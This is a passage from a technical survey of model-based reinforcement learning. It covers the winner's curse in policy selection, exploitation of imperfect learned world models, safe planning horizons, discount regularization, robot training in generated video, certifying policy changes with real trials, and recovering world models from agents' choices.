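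Suppose five policies all have a real return of 50. The model's errors in predicted return are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. One such model might predict returns of 44, 49, 51, 53 and 57. The planner chooses the policy with a predicted return of 57, but its real return is 50. Over many such models, the highest of the five predictions averages 55.8, although each prediction on its own is unbiased.

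The choice does not reduce the return here because the policies are equally good. If instead one of the 100 policies has a real return of 55 and the rest have 50, the planner picks the better policy only about 8% of the time, because at least one of the other 99 usually has an error large enough to make its estimated return higher. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists names for this effect, including the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise.

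An error bound for a single policy is not guaranteed to hold for a policy chosen because the model predicts it will do well. In the example, for any one policy fixed in advance, the probability that the model overrates it by more than 8.2 is only 5%. But the planner compares all the predictions before choosing, and each policy is another chance for a large error. A uniform bound covers all the policies at once, and the simplest way to get one is to divide the permitted 5% failure probability equally among them.

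| Number of equally good policies | Average overestimate for the chosen policy | Chance that it exceeds 8.2 | Uniform 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 23% | 11.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 99.4% | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | nearly 100% | 26.6 |

The uniform bound grows slowly with the number of policies, but that number can be enormous. With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic policies. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse a planner that has n samples from every state-action pair. Their bound on the error in the average next-state value is proportional to

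√(log(2·S·A·|Π|/δ) / (2n)),

where |Π| is the number of policies it has to cover. For 10 states and 2 actions, covering all 1,024 policies takes about twice as much data as covering one. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, it takes 180 times as much.

These figures are pessimistic because policies that visit the same states are affected by the same model errors there. A proof can also avoid counting policies, as in Agarwal, Kakade and Yang's analysis of planning with a simulator.

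### Errors that a second dataset repeats

One remedy is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data. This works if the second model's predictions are unbiased, because its random errors are independent of which policy was chosen. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this approach can fail badly if the models share a bias.

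For example, suppose a common action has a real return of 45 and a rare one has a real return of 20. To avoid overfitting, the training method pulls estimates based on few data towards a default of 50. If the rare action's data get a weight of 10%, its estimate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, apart from noise. The planner therefore prefers it to the common action. A second model, trained the same way on other data, also predicts about 47, which appears to confirm the choice.

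Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, in which no policy could achieve higher employment than random assignment. A standard model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, which used the same kind of evaluation, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could have produced these estimates even if there were no real gains, though it does not prove that the gains were false. Of 55 papers on data-driven policies that the researchers found in one leading management journal, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

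### Defining exploitation by reversed preferences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of model exploitation that depends only on how a model ranks policies. A real environment and a learned model are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The robot's jump is an example, since the model ranks it above rolling forward although its real return is lower.

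The paper's main theorem shows that such reversals are almost impossible to rule out. For any two models of a finite environment, every set of policies that contains an open subset includes a pair that the models rank in opposite orders, unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, ties included. A set contains an open subset if it includes a policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's.

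The proof compares the gradients of the real return J and the predicted return Ĵ with respect to the policy's action probabilities. If the two gradients at a policy point in different directions, some small change to that policy raises J and lowers Ĵ. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies, the first with the higher real return and the second with the higher predicted return.

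The remaining possibility is that the gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero in the open subset. By the Bellman equations, each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this alignment extends from the open subset to the whole space of policies. Ĵ is therefore constant along any path of policies with equal J. Such a path connects any two policies with equal J, so Ĵ must be an increasing function of J. The models are then equivalent, which contradicts the assumption.

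### When a reversal is too small to matter

The theorem holds however small the model's error is. A model that is wrong by one part in a billion is still exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly. Restricting the policies to those close to optimal, or to those close to deterministic, does not prevent this, because both sets still contain open subsets.

But many reversals are harmless. For example, on the robot's track without the jump, a policy can mix "forward" with "wait". Policy A goes forward with probability 1 in cell 1 and 0.321 in cell 2, while policy B goes forward with probability 0.5 in both. A's real return is slightly better, at 6.129 against 6.125, but the model predicts 6.429 for A and 6.432 for B, so it ranks B higher. This counts as exploitation under the definition, but a competent planner would lose nothing, because it would choose "always forward", which is the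 best policy both in the model and in reality.

The theorem therefore proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that planning will find it or that finding it would cause a large loss. The loss depends on the gap in real return between the policy chosen and the best one. A tiny gap in predicted return doesn't mean the loss is small, since the model may predict a slightly higher return for a policy that is far worse in reality.

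### Finite sets and the contrast with reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which the transitions stay fixed and two reward functions disagree about which of two policies is better. The same theorem covers both cases on policy sets with an open subset, but the results differ on finite sets, such as the set of deterministic policies.

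For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies allows a non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to the true one but does not reverse the order of any two policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line.) The proof gradually changes the true reward R into its negative, −R, which reverses the ranking of the policies. At the first point where two policies with different returns under R become tied, the ranking has changed but no pair has been reversed.

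This argument does not apply to transitions, because probabilities cannot be negated. The paper also gives a task in which no such model exists. The task has two states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one state. Whatever the transitions are, the first policy has the highest return and the second the lowest. All transition models are therefore equivalent on these three policies.

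Every model in this example ranks the three policies correctly, so it contains no exploitation, although the paper presents it as a sign that exploitation persists on finite sets. The example shows that a *different* ranking without reversals is not guaranteed to exist. By the definitions, such a ranking can differ from the true one only in its ties. The paper does not determine which tasks and finite sets allow one.

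Let g be the smallest nonzero difference in real return between any two policies in a finite set. If every predicted return is within g/2 of the real one, the model cannot rank a worse policy above a better one. But g may be extremely small when the set is large, which would make this accuracy hard to achieve.

### Deriving the safe horizon

To ignore negligible reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. The environment and the model are ε-exploitable if, for some π and π′,

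J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

(J(π) − Ĵ(π)) + (Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)) > 2ε,

so the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the two policies. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon and δ the largest TV error in any state and for any action. For known rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma limits the error in any predicted return to

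B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

No reversal larger than ε can occur if B ≤ ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving the resulting quadratic equation for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

With a tolerance of 1 and a TV error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.909. The model must be far more accurate for longer horizons. At γ = 0.99, excluding reversals larger than 10 requires

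δ ≤ ε/((h−1)(h−ε)) = 10/(99 × 90) ≈ 0.0011.

The paper also offers a simpler rule, h < √(ε/δ), which gives 10 instead of 11 in the first example. Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires a model four times as accurate.

The formula is tight in the worst case. If one action keeps the robot on the dock, another makes it roll off permanently with probability δ, and the model swaps the two, both gaps equal B exactly. The bound is looser for less contrived models. The paper compares several pairs of three-state models at γ = 0.9, using policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. In one pair, with a TV distance of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. In another, with a TV distance of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79.

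The safe horizon limits reversals, but it does not limit the planner's loss to ε. A pair of policies counts as a reversal only if the gaps in predicted and real return both exceed ε, so a model can meet the condition while predicting a slightly higher return for a much worse policy. In the earlier example with the "work" and "gamble" actions, the model predicts practically equal returns for two policies whose real returns are 99.5 and 0.

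Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε requires B ≤ ε/2, because the errors for the best policy and the chosen one can add. For a loss of at most 1 with a TV error of 0.01, the allowed horizon falls from 11 to 7.8. For a loss of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, the TV error must be below about 0.0005, half the previous figure.

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, bound the loss directly. They look for sets of recommended actions from which any sequence of choices stays within a fixed loss of the optimum under every plausible model. They prove that finding a violation is NP-hard in general, but computable bounds can still certify many cases. In a model of blood pressure treatment for 32 million US adults with more than one admissible option, they certified alternative treatments for 93.6%, with a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. When they ignored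 uncertainty in the blood pressure and cholesterol forecasts, their construction met the limit for only 0.2%.

### Planning with a shorter horizon than the task

A designer cannot change how much later rewards matter, but can plan as if they mattered less. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues separate the discount factor used to evaluate the policy from a smaller one used to plan it. Let h be the planning horizon and h_eval the task's own. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples per state-action pair, they show that with probability at least 1−δ (here a failure probability) the loss is at most

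(h_eval − h) + 2h² · √(log(2·S·A·|Π_h|/δ) / (2n)).

The first term is bias, the loss from ignoring later rewards even with a perfect model. The second is overfitting, which grows with the horizon. The set Π_h contains the policies that are optimal for at least one transition model at planning horizon h, given the known rewards. With h = 1, only immediate rewards count, so the set contains a single policy if no two actions tie. The set never shrinks as h grows, and for long horizons it usually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S deterministic policies. A short horizon therefore leaves the planner fewer policies that could overfit errors in the data.

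As an example, the bound can be calculated at 95% confidence for a task with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99, counting all 1,024 policies at every horizon. With 10,000 samples per state-action pair, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10. With a million samples per pair, it is lowest at about 96. The horizon that minimises the bound correctly grows with more data, but the bound's values are nearly useless, since even the lowest one at 10,000 samples allows a loss of 95 out of 100.

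The experiments were more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size. For each environment, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed far below the true 0.99. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which tests policies in a model fitted to held-out data, came close to the best fixed choice at every dataset size.

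The safe horizon and this result both favour shorter planning with a poor model, but the safe horizon compares policies by their returns at the shorter horizon and doesn't account for the bias from ignoring later rewards. If the task's effective horizon is 100, planning with a horizon of 11 may exclude large reversals over those 11 steps and still miss a reward that comes after 50 steps.

Random environments also favour short horizons, because their states mix quickly and few actions have lasting effects. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the benefit depends strongly on the mixing rate, the number of samples and how evenly the data cover the states.

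The jumping robot shows what can go wrong with uneven data. At γ = 0.9, the model predicts a return of 9 for jumping and 7.92 for rolling forward. At γ = 0.5, the predictions are 1.0 and 0.45. The jump now looks more than twice as good because the model predicts that it brings the reward sooner.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, explain this weakness. They prove that lowering the discount factor from γ to (1−w)γ leads to the same policy as keeping γ and replacing every predicted distribution P̂(·|s, a) by

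(1−w) · P̂(·|s, a) + w · v,

where v is the same distribution for all states and actions. Mixing in v adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect the choice. In Bayesian terms, this is like adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. With w = ½, an action with 1,000 records gets 1,000 imaginary ones, while an action with a single record gets only one. The correction is strongest where the data need it least.

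Rathnam and colleagues instead set the strength separately for each state and action. For the robot, it is enough to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each action's record. The estimated chance of success falls from 1 to 2/3 for the jump, but only from 0.9 to 0.83 for a forward command. The predicted returns become 6.0 for jumping and 7.8 for rolling forward, so the planner correctly chooses to roll.

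Other methods limit the number of predicted steps rather than the discount factor. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses how far to plan from each state using an estimate of the accumulated model error around it. In *HaM-World* (2026), planning further ahead with the same learned model did not consistently raise the return. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little sign of model exploitation on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. Predicted and actual returns stayed close in 30 test episodes, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned from a real observation at every step.

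### Robots that practise in generated video

Model exploitation has become a practical problem for robots that learn from generated video. The policy here is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A video model predicts what the camera would show next, and another network judges whether the robot has completed its task. If the video shows a grasp succeeding when it would fail in reality, training rewards the movements that led to it.

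*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two repairs that match the theory. It starts many simulated runs from recorded states close to the decisive moment, which reduces the number of predicted steps. It also collects new data with the improved policy and refits the video model. In tests on four groups of simulated tasks, with 2,500 recorded runs per group, the method raised the average success rate of policies trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that keeps its video model fixed, reached 50.9% with the same number of runs and made no progress on the longest tasks. The two methods use different video models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repairs. On a real Franka arm, with 30 trials for each of three tasks, success rose from 51% to 80%. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues state that they have no regret bound for the resulting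 policy.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the video model fixed and reduces the reward where the video looks unreliable. A separate network gives each clip a score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives (1 − αH) times the predicted reward. This resembles the penalties used in pessimistic planning, but no theorem shows that the reduced return is a lower bound on the real one. On three of the four task groups, the method averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without refitting. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group on the benchmark itself, which could account for this difference. On a real robot, their policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the policy before any training in the video model. There were too few trials to distinguish the three policies.

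The training data are one source of false successes. *VLAW* (2026) argues that robot video models predict success too often because their datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and it adds real runs that include failures. But when *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced the method on a simulated task, the policy's success rate declined. The generated videos did not always follow the robot's commands, so a run could look successful while teaching the policy the wrong link between movement and result. *WoVR+* (2026), the successor to WoVR, redesigns the simulator partly because some imagined successes still fail in real execution.

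### Repairing a model with judgements of plausibility

People can often see that a predicted event is impossible even if they could not demonstrate the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to correct the transition model. An annotator sees two short sequences and chooses the more realistic one. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log probabilities that the model gives to the two sequences, training treats the probability of choosing the first as

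1/(1 + e^(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)).

Fitting this formula to the answers raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to impossible ones. The question has to be about realism, because an annotator who compares two routes through a maze by how well they solve it may prefer one that passes through a wall, which would reinforce the exploitation.

Each comparison carries so little information that, in simple games, training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match or beat training on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons mostly from states where an ensemble of networks disagrees. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random. In 20-by-20 mazes, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and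 to 93.2% with random states. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, RENEW improved the trained model, whereas comparisons from random states made it worse.

In these tests, a program that knew the true next state answered every question correctly, and no people took part. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and disagreement, but not whether planning in the repaired model led to better policies. Even at 97.2% accuracy, the safe horizon is short. In a deterministic maze, a wrong prediction means that the model gives the real next state a probability of at most one half, so the largest TV error is at least 0.5. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then at most 2.4 steps. Choosing questions by disagreement also misses errors that all the networks share.

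## What real trials can reveal and certify about a learned model

The bounds in the earlier sections have to hold for every policy the planner might pick, and for most learned models they are too large to be useful. A designer who can still run the real system can instead test whether the finished model is accurate enough for one intended use, such as replacing the current policy with a particular new one. This test requires fresh trials, which were not used to learn the model or the policies. The designer also has to choose the trials deliberately, because just watching the agent at work can leave basic questions unanswered.

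### Planner or model?

When an agent that plans with a learned model does badly, the fault may lie with the planner or with the model. Zhu and colleagues define the two shares by a thought experiment. Keep the planner's search method and computing budget as they are, but give it the true model, and let π° be the policy it then produces. The loss splits into

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)].

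The first bracket is the planner's share and the second is the model's. The model's share can be negative, because a wrong model may by luck lead a poor planner to a good policy.

Recorded runs may contain no information about how the loss splits between the planner and the model. Suppose a robot faces three doors. The left door leads to an empty room, the right door leads to a charger worth 1, and the middle door leads to the charger with an unknown probability p. The learned model predicts an empty room behind every door. The planner compares only the left and middle doors, and chooses left in a tie. The robot therefore always goes left, so its runs contain no information about p, and it loses 1 compared with the best policy. With the true model, the planner would choose the middle door and earn p on average, so the planner's share of the loss is 1 − p and the model's share is p.

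The recorded runs look the same whatever p is. The best estimate from them is one half for each share, which can be wrong by one half however many such runs are recorded. Inspecting the planner and the model does not help either, and the model predicts perfectly what happens behind the door the robot takes. Only trying the middle door reveals p. In 400 pairs of small environments built on this pattern, Zhu and colleagues attributed failures correctly 50.25% of the time from passive records and 100% after targeted trials.

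### Certifying one change of policy

Zhu and colleagues therefore ask whether a particular new policy beats the current one, which trials can answer. The model's overall accuracy does not determine the answer. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.495, but the model gives the second a probability of 0.505. The TV error is only 0.01, yet the model ranks the worse action higher. If the two success probabilities are close enough, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the choice, although the loss is then tiny too. Conversely, even a TV error of 1 can be harmless, as with value-equivalent models.

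The rule compares the predicted gain with the error that matters for this one comparison. For a current policy π₀ and a candidate π₁, the certified margin is

T = S − B − ξ.

S is an estimate of the predicted gain Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) from simulated runs, and ξ bounds the sampling error of that estimate. B bounds how far the model's errors can distort the gain. The agent switches to π₁ only if T is positive, but a T that is not positive does not mean π₁ is worse. If S exceeds ξ but T is not positive, π₁ looks promising and the designer runs real trials of it.

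An agent that replans at every step can apply the same test in each state. It takes the planner's action only if it can certify that taking this action and then following π₀ beats following π₀ immediately. Otherwise it follows π₀. The resulting policy is never worse than π₀ on average, because its total gain is the sum of its actions' true advantages over π₀ in the states it actually visits, and the test accepts a planner's action only if its advantage is positive. This argument needs bounds that hold in all these states at once.

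In small simulated environments, the rule reduced the share of harmful decisions from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on language models that call software tools. In these tests, a learned model proposes a revision of the agent's first action. For Llama-3.1-8B, average success was 63.5% without revisions, 50.8% when the agent accepted every revision, and 91.6% with the rule. On one of the three benchmarks, the first actions succeeded 65% of the time, the revisions 67%, and the rule's choices between them 98.6%. The first action and the revision must therefore almost never fail on the same request, which makes this benchmark unusually well suited to a selection rule.

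### Where the error bound comes from

The designer can calibrate B on earlier comparisons whose true gains are known from real runs. The designer first uses some of these comparisons to fit a rough score u(x) that predicts the model's error on a comparison x. For each of n other comparisons, the designer then records the excess, which is the actual error minus the score. For a risk level α, B is u(x) plus the k-th smallest excess, or zero if that sum is negative, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. With 99 comparisons and α = 5%, the designer uses the 95th smallest excess. With fewer than 19 comparisons, the method gives no finite B at this risk level.

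If ξ fails with probability at most δ, the rule accepts a candidate that is no improvement with probability at most α + δ. The calibration assumes that the new comparison is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that they all come from the same source and their order carries no information. Refitting the model or making the planner search harder than before can break this assumption. Calibration also requires return errors, and errors in predicted images cannot replace them without a proven link between the two.

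The guarantee limits bad accepted changes as a share of all requests, not of accepted requests. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts one request in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be bad and the guarantee would still hold.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) applies a similar test to planners that use video models. It measures the planner's margin over a policy that always takes the same action, then subtracts allowances for the model's error on validation data and for how well the data support the planner's choices. Both allowances are estimates, so a margin that remains positive is evidence of improvement but not a guarantee.

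### The price of a small advantage

The number of real trials needed to identify the better of two actions grows with the inverse square of the difference in their success probabilities. Suppose one action succeeds with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, and the other succeeds half the time. Zhu and colleagues show that any method needs at least 2.65/(16γ²) trials to choose the better action with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. That is about 1,660 trials for a difference of one percentage point and 166,000 for a tenth of a point. Choosing the trials adaptively does not lower this bound.

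They also give a sufficient number for environments with S states, A actions, H steps and known rewards between 0 and 1. Let q be the model's largest TV error. A comparison's margin is its predicted gain minus H(H−1)·q, and s is this margin divided by H(H−1). An audit that tries every state-action pair n times certifies the comparison with probability at least 1−α if

n > (2/s²) · [S·log 2 + log(4SA/α)].

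For 16 states, 4 actions, 8 steps and α = 5%, certifying a margin of 1 out of a possible 8 takes about 123,000 trials per state-action pair, or 7.9 million in total. The same audit covers every later comparison with an equal or larger margin, including those the designer chooses after seeing the results, because the audit bounds the transition probabilities rather than the return of a particular policy. In one experiment, a shared audit of 664 trials covered 200 comparisons that would have taken 350,400 trials to audit separately.

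### Errors that two policies share

Bounding the error of each policy separately can be wasteful, because a ranking depends only on differences. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, subtract the simulation identity for one policy from that for another. Let Δ_π be the one-step error r − r̂ + γ(P − P̂)V̂ for policy π. For two policies π and μ,

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = 1/(1−γ) · [average of Δ_π over d^π − average of Δ_μ over d^μ].

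If the two averages are equal, the predicted gap is exact however wrong the returns are. To turn this into a bound, choose any function c(s, a) to represent the shared error. If Δ_π stays within ε_π of c and Δ_μ within ε_μ, the error in the predicted gap is at most

[ε_π + ε_μ + (max c − min c) · TV(d^π, d^μ)] / (1−γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the model understates every reward by 0.1. Every predicted return is then 10 too low, and separate bounds on two policies' returns would allow the predicted gap between them to be wrong by 20. The relative bound is zero because the shared error c is 0.1 everywhere. If c instead varies between 0 and 0.1 from state to state, and the two policies' occupancies differ by a TV distance of 0.05, the relative bound is 0.5.

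The policy with the highest predicted return therefore falls short of the truly best policy's return by at most the model's error in predicting the gap between the two. This does not help with the jumping robot, because its model overstates the return from jumping far more than the return from rolling forward, so the two errors barely cancel. The bound also contains the true transition probabilities, so a designer still needs real trials to use it.

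### Forty-five policies on two tasks

Ariq and Ahmad tested how this works in practice on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. For each task they trained 45 policies with three algorithms, and fitted an ensemble of five networks to 500,000 transitions. They then compared each policy's average return over 128 simulated runs with its average over 50 real episodes of 500 steps. ("Real" here means the original simulator.)

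The model ranked the policies well. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. Ignoring ties, this means the model correctly ordered about 98% of the 990 pairs of policies for the cheetah and about 90% for the walker.

The evidence that shared errors explain this is strong only for the walker. For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted gap was 0.106 times the sum of the two separate errors for the walker and 0.674 times for the cheetah. Ariq and Ahmad had set 0.7 as the threshold for success, but two independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero would also give about 0.7, so the cheetah result is little evidence that the errors cancel.

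The audit method RAVEL runs pairs of policies from the same starting conditions and uses the results to correct the predicted gap between them. A few audits would be enough if the model's errors on the two runs were similar, but the errors had average correlations of only 0.007 and 0.090, probably because different policies soon reach different states. Pairing the runs changed the spread of the estimates by less than 3%.

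After eight audits, which took 64 real episodes, RAVEL could certify its choice of the best policy in 13.2% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker. The confidence intervals were almost always correct but very wide. With 32 policies, at most eight audits per pair and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives an interval that extends to either side by 1.8 times the largest assumed error in the gap. For the walker, with a budget of two or four audits, RAVEL's uncertified choices were better than those of a method that used only real episodes, but with eight audits they were worse.

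In a final test, Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps in the frozen model. Average real return fell by 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker. Average predicted return also fell, by 4.6 and 17.5, whereas in the usual pattern of exploitation it rises while real performance drops. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9. Neither two audits nor four detected any of the failures.

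The results from two tasks show that a model can rank existing policies well and still be a poor guide for improving them, and that a model that ranks policies well may still take many real trials to audit. Two tasks, each with one fitted ensemble and one set of 45 policies, are too few to estimate how often this happens. The test did not include physical robots or models that predict images.

Good rankings may be harder to obtain on physical robots. In *AnyRank* (2026), simulated runs in a video model correlated well with the real progress of seven robot policies, but mainly because one policy stood apart from the rest. The runs were of little help in ordering the other six. On another task, 50 real trials per policy could not separate two of the policies. This is unsurprising because, when success rates are near one half, 50 trials per policy can detect only differences of about 20 percentage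 points or more.

A high correlation between an evaluator's scores and real performance also doesn't rule out choosing a bad policy. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) collects the validation results of eleven papers on robot-policy evaluators. For each result, it calculates the largest possible loss in real performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from choosing the policy the evaluator ranks first. For an evaluator based on Google's Veo video model, the largest possible loss is at least 0.70, despite a correlation of 0.88 over eight policies. A different statistic, v, gives a better guarantee. It is the average, over all policies, of each policy's largest real performance gap to any policy that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. With K policies, the loss from choosing the top-ranked one is at most K·v. In the same Veo test, v is 0.03, so the loss is at most 0.24.

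### Reading a model off an agent's choices

All these results concern how well an agent can do with a given model. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well on enough goals must have learned the transition probabilities, even if it was trained without a model. An outsider can calculate these probabilities from the agent's choices.

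Goals replace rewards here. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching cell 1, going forward and landing in cell 2, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of achieving the goal is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose the robot on the track has an extra action that returns it to cell 1, and a questioner wants to know how often "forward" works there. The questioner offers the robot a choice of two goals, each involving ten forward commands in cell 1. The robot achieves one goal if at most r of the commands move it, and the other if more than r do. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The true success rate is 0.8, so the chance of at most seven moves is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A perfect agent therefore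 chooses "more than r" up to r = 7 and switches to "at most r" at r = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10. An agent with a failure rate of 50% might switch at 8 or 9, so even its choices reveal the probability to within about 0.1.

In general, the recovered model satisfies

|P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ),

where P on the right is short for P(s′|s, a). For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.019 at depth 1,001. Rare transitions can escape. If P = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, and the rare event may be the one in which the robot tips over. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything, because one policy can be optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probability is.

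The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging, fully observed environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also act deterministically. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as their average failure rate was low. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted models from the learned action values of model-free agents that controlled a simulated two-jointed arm. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98.

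### Weaker assumptions and partial models

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to stochastic agents, provided δ is below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could choose between the two goals by coin toss, which would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by having the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the success rate is 0.8, seven successes in a row are slightly likelier than one failure (0.210 against 0.200), but eight are less likely (0.168). The agent's choices in these two comparisons place the rate between 0.797 and 0.812.

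The theorem also holds if the agent cannot observe the state fully, which Cifuentes points out is odd. Even if all states look the same, an agent that succeeds at these goals must know the transition probabilities. There is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first one, about which goal is more likely to be met, so succeeding is close to answering a direct question about the probability. The theorem is less informative about an agent that is good at ordinary tasks but has never had to estimate such probabilities, for example how often its wheels slip. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

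Nor can an imperfect agent be equally reliable at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no suboptimal policy that is deterministic and looks only at the current state and goal can keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 100% at all depths. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent subgoals does only 37% as well on the whole sequence. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. If δ is below ½ on these goals, the error is at most

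[ 1/(2(n+1)) + δ·P(1−P) ] / (1−2δ).

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 0.035. However, the certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge of a transition only after someone has measured that transition's probability.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) restricts the claim to actions that achieve what the agent intends, such as grasping a block with nothing on top of it. Competence with these actions implies an accurate model of them, but does not show whether the agent models other actions accurately. The result also allows the agent to do badly on some goals. Suppose its success probability falls more than 0.1 below the best possible on at most a tenth of goals of depth 100, and that these failures are independent. Then, with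 a probability of at least 98%, the recovered probability of an outcome is within 0.155 of the true value.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average and allows random policies. It notes that the recovered probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the robot would have landed a jump on an occasion when it chose to roll instead.

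### How a useful model can still be wrong

These converse theorems are consistent with the earlier examples of models that support good decisions while misdescribing the environment, because the theorems require the agent to serve many more goals. In one example, a robot enters bay A or bay B with equal probability, and a value-equivalent model always predicts bay A. This error is harmless while both bays are worth the same. But if the robot can choose between the goals of entering bay A ten times in ten tries and entering bay B at least once in ten tries, a planner that trusts the model picks the first. That goal has a chance of about one in a thousand of success, whereas the second almost always succeeds, so the agent fails the competence assumption. Each additional goal makes some previously harmless errors harmful, and the counting goals in the proofs leave almost no harmless errors.

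Ariq and Ahmad's models only needed to rank 45 policies for a single reward function, so they could be wrong about much else. Zhu and colleagues' certificates are similarly limited, because each covers only one comparison.

The converse theorems describe what an agent's choices imply, but do not show that it plans with a model internally. They are also compatible with the result that passive observation cannot separate a planner's faults from a model's, because Richens and colleagues' questioner sets the goals, sees the agent's response to each and assumes that the agent is competent. Someone who watches the robot at the three doors has none of these advantages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that if the goal is unknown too, behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the model, because many goal-model pairs would produce the same actions.

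## When a controller designed on a learned model keeps the real system stable

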